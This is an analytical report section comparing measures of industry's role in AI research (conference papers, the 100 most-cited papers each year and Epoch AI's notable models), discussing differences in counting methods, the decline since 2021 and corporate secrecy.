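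## Industry's share of conference papers, most-cited papers and notable models

Companies account for about 7% of the world's AI papers in the more reliable of Stanford HAI's counts. Their share looks much larger in three narrower samples: papers at leading conferences, each year's 100 most-cited papers, and the AI models that the research group Epoch AI lists as notable.

| Sample | What gets a work included | What counts as industry | Industry's figure |
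|---|---|---|---|
| All AI papers, 2023 | A computer science label and AI content | Industry's part of all sector credits (probable rule) | 7.1% |
| Leading conferences, 2020 | Acceptance by reviewers | At least one company co-author | 38% |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2023 | Citations | Company authors only | 7 papers |
| 100 most-cited papers, 2023 | Citations | Company and university authors together | 25 papers |
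| Notable models, 2025 | Epoch AI's judgement | Companies only | 87 of 95 |

The counting rules differ along with the samples, so these figures are not directly comparable.

### Leading conferences

AI researchers present much of their most important work at conferences, and the leading ones are selective. In 2025, NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, about one in four (NeurIPS, 2025).

The best-known study of who writes such papers is a 2023 *Science* article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, which the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy introduces on its page *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author grew from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and other definitions of an industry paper gave similar results.

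The 38% counts every paper with at least one company author, whereas Stanford HAI appears to divide credit among sectors. If all 38 company papers in every 100 also had university authors, and each sector got one credit per paper, there would be 138 credits and companies would have 27.5% of them. That share would be higher if companies had written some of the papers alone, and a little lower if some papers also had government or nonprofit authors. Even 27.5% is almost four times industry's 7.2% share of all AI papers for data year 2021, so most of the gap between 38% and 7.2% comes from which papers are counted rather than how credit is assigned.

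Companies rarely publish without universities, however. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of these, 27.6% had at least one industry author, but only 2.7% had industry authors alone, so about nine in ten papers with an industry author also had an academic one. The share with an industry author was over a third at EMNLP, a leading conference in the field, and peaked at 36% across all venues in 2022.

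More recent studies suggest that the long rise has ended. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined all 56,800 papers from 2014 to 2024 at five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS). A language model judged from each paper's text whether any author worked in industry. Among the 52,328 papers the model classed as empirical, the share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell notably, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014.

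Coakley and colleagues sometimes describe this as a fall in the number of industry papers, but their chart shows percentages. The five conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014. Companies could have published as many papers as before, or more, and still lost share because academic output grew faster.

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found similar timing for joint papers. They took affiliations from the PDFs of 20,549 papers at AAAI and IJCAI from 2010 to 2023. The share written jointly by companies and academia was flat until 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021, and then fell. Joint papers made up 9% over the whole period, far below the level in the *Science* article, which drew on a much larger set of papers and also counted those by companies alone. The two studies are therefore better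 evidence for a common turning point than for any particular level.

Both studies took affiliations from the papers themselves, so gaps in OpenAlex's records cannot have caused the decline. This is another reason to doubt that the jump in industry's share of all papers in the 2026 edition was mostly real growth. Yamauchi and Katsurai also warn that the usual databases omit AAAI and IJCAI papers or record them inaccurately. If companies are more active at such conferences than elsewhere, these omissions would make their share of all AI papers look too small.

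Joint work on preprints has been steadier. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) compares the number of joint academic and industry papers on arXiv with the number expected if authors from the two sectors mixed at random. An index of one would mean the two numbers were equal. From 2021 through 2025 the index was below one every month, typically between 0.33 and 0.47 after a correction for unknown affiliations. The number of joint papers rose, largely because monthly output grew from about 1,000 papers to more than 4,000.

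*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) mapped the institutions behind every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 but gave no totals by sector. It noted that many leading authors now hold both a university post and a research position at a major AI lab. Because one such author can make a paper "joint", a joint paper is weak evidence that two institutions worked together, and it does not show which of them paid for the work or chose the topic.

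### The 100 most-cited papers

Stanford HAI identifies the most influential papers by taking the 150 most-cited AI papers of each publication year from OpenAlex and narrowing them to 100 by review, also using citation data from Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. It checks the authors' organisations too, so missing affiliations affect this count less than the count of all papers. It places each paper in a single group according to its authors' sectors.

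| Authors' sectors | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia only | 34 | 27 | 42 | – |
| Industry only | 17 | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| Industry and academia | 31 | 35 | 25 | – |
| Other combinations | 17 | 17 | 24 | – |
| Other | 1 | – | 2 | – |
| Industry only, or with academia | 48 | 54 | 32 | – |

The 2022 figures add up to 98 because two papers had authors of unknown sector. The 2026 edition repeats the country chart where the 2024 sector chart should be, so the only 2024 figure available is the industry-only count given in the text.

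The industry-only row greatly understates companies' role. Companies contributed to at least 48 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 but only about 8% of all AI papers that year, so their share of the most-cited papers was about six times their share of all papers. By 2023 the ratio had fallen to roughly four.

The fall after 2022 is probably real. The "other combinations" group, which includes papers by companies and government bodies, grew by seven papers in 2023. It may include some company authors, but only an implausibly large shift into that group would offset a loss of 22 papers elsewhere. Google's count alone dropped from 20 papers in 2022 to eight in 2023, according to Stanford HAI. The further change from seven industry-only papers to six means little, and companies remained prominent in 2024, when Google had seven papers in the top 100 and Microsoft had five. Unless the two companies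 wrote some of these together, at least half of the twelve had authors from outside industry.

*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites research by Klinger and colleagues, who found that papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as other papers. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Liang and colleagues, who found that papers by industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and to disrupt earlier lines of work.

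Citations are an imperfect measure of scientific contribution. The most-cited papers of 2023 include OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, Meta's on Llama 2 and Google's on PaLM-E. Researchers often cite these reports to identify a model they used or tested, so some of the citations reflect the model's popularity rather than the report's findings. Rankings of recent papers can also change as citations accumulate.

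### Notable models

Epoch AI compiles its list of notable models by hand. According to Stanford HAI's summary, the criteria include an advance on the state of the art, historical significance and a high citation rate. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies alone produced 87, companies and universities together five, academia alone one, and other organisations two. Industry's share is 91.6% if only the models companies made alone are counted, and 96.8% if the joint models are included.

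Academia led the list of notable models until 2014. In the 2025 edition, industry's share jumped from about 60% of the models for 2023 to 90% of those for 2024, and none of the 2024 models came from academia alone. Part of this jump may be temporary, because Epoch AI keeps adding older models. Its total for 2024 grew from 61 in the 2025 edition to 98 in the 2026 edition. Stanford HAI cautions that an academic paper introducing an important design may take years to gain recognition, while a new model from a large company attracts attention at once. Academic models are therefore more likely to be missing from the latest years.

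The criteria also favour large and expensive systems, though none mentions size or cost. A general-purpose language model usually has to match or beat the best existing systems to advance the state of the art, which tends to require more computing power, more data and larger teams. In the *Science* article, industry's share of the ten largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times as large as academia's. A university can meet the other two criteria with cheap but influential work, but that work may not be a model. A new theorem, dataset or way of testing models could shape the field without appearing on the list.

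Frequent releases add to companies' lead. OpenAI had 19 of the 95 models on the list for 2025, Google had 12 and Alibaba had 11, together 44% of the total. A company that releases several versions of a product in a year can receive several entries, while a university group might spend that year on one paper. The list also includes models whose makers disclose little about them. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and only four with open-source code.

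### Research that companies do not publish

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI links the fall in companies' top-cited papers to secrecy, with many industrial labs publishing less often or disclosing fewer details as competition has grown. The 2026 edition adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive models. In 2020, by contrast, notable models with open-source training code were about as common as those with unreleased code.

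Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now hold back the work closest to commercial applications and send conferences research that resembles academic work. Their evidence on openness fits this explanation. They checked whether papers included seven kinds of information that help others repeat an experiment, such as code, datasets and hardware details. Academic papers did better until 2017, but papers with industry authors have done better in most comparisons since 2018. Over the whole decade, the difference between the sectors could be due to chance.

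Companies have therefore become more open in their conference papers but more secretive about their leading models. They may now publish mainly what they do not need to protect, which would explain both trends. But stricter conference rules or a general move towards sharing code could also explain the better documentation. The share of all empirical papers with open code rose from 13% in 2014 to 69% in 2024.

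This evidence is indirect. It shows how companies' visible output has changed but not how much research they keep private, and it comes from outside observers rather than the labs' own publication rules. Companies that released results more slowly would have lower paper counts for a time, even if they eventually published everything.

Paper counts can also miss public reports. Research catalogues cover arXiv, which hosts the reports on GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM-E. But OpenAlex depends on sources such as Crossref, so it will probably miss a document that a company posts only on its own website, without a DOI, unless another source supplies a record. Epoch AI could still list the model that the document describes. A move from arXiv to company websites would therefore reduce industry's share of papers without affecting its share of notable models.

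### Which measure shows leadership

These figures may mean that companies lead the field in a way that counts of all papers don't show. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* argues that a few companies have come to dominate AI research through better access to data, computing power and skilled people. Ahmed and colleagues report that almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went to industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. They also examined 20 standard tests of AI performance and found that industry, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time since 2020.

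Counting every paper equally can hide such dominance. In 2017, researchers at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI labs, introduced the transformer, the design that underlies most of today's language models. Yet the AI Index counts the paper that introduced it the same as a paper nobody has cited.

An opposing view is that universities still produce most public knowledge about AI, and that lists of models mainly measure spending. The most-cited papers are stronger evidence of universities' contribution than the total count, which could include many unimportant papers. Academia, alone or with industry, contributed to at least 65 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021, 62 in 2022 and 67 in 2023. In 2023, academia alone produced 42 of them, six times as many as industry alone.

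The disagreement is partly about the word "lead". Companies clearly lead in building the most capable models. The model list may exaggerate their margin, but companies also lead on performance tests, which do not depend on Epoch AI's choices. They may not have made most of the discoveries behind those models, since a company can build on published methods from anywhere. Spending still matters to research, because some questions about very large models can be studied only by people with access to them. Academics without it have to work on other problems or join a company.

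The decline in companies' share of conference and top-cited papers since about 2021 is harder to interpret. If companies had lost research capacity, their share of notable models would probably have fallen too, but it rose. Greater secrecy could explain this pattern, as could a shift of staff from publishable research to product development. Academic output may also have grown faster, particularly at conferences. If secrecy is the cause, paper counts now miss more of companies' research, but under the other two explanations the decline would reflect a real change in who does the research.
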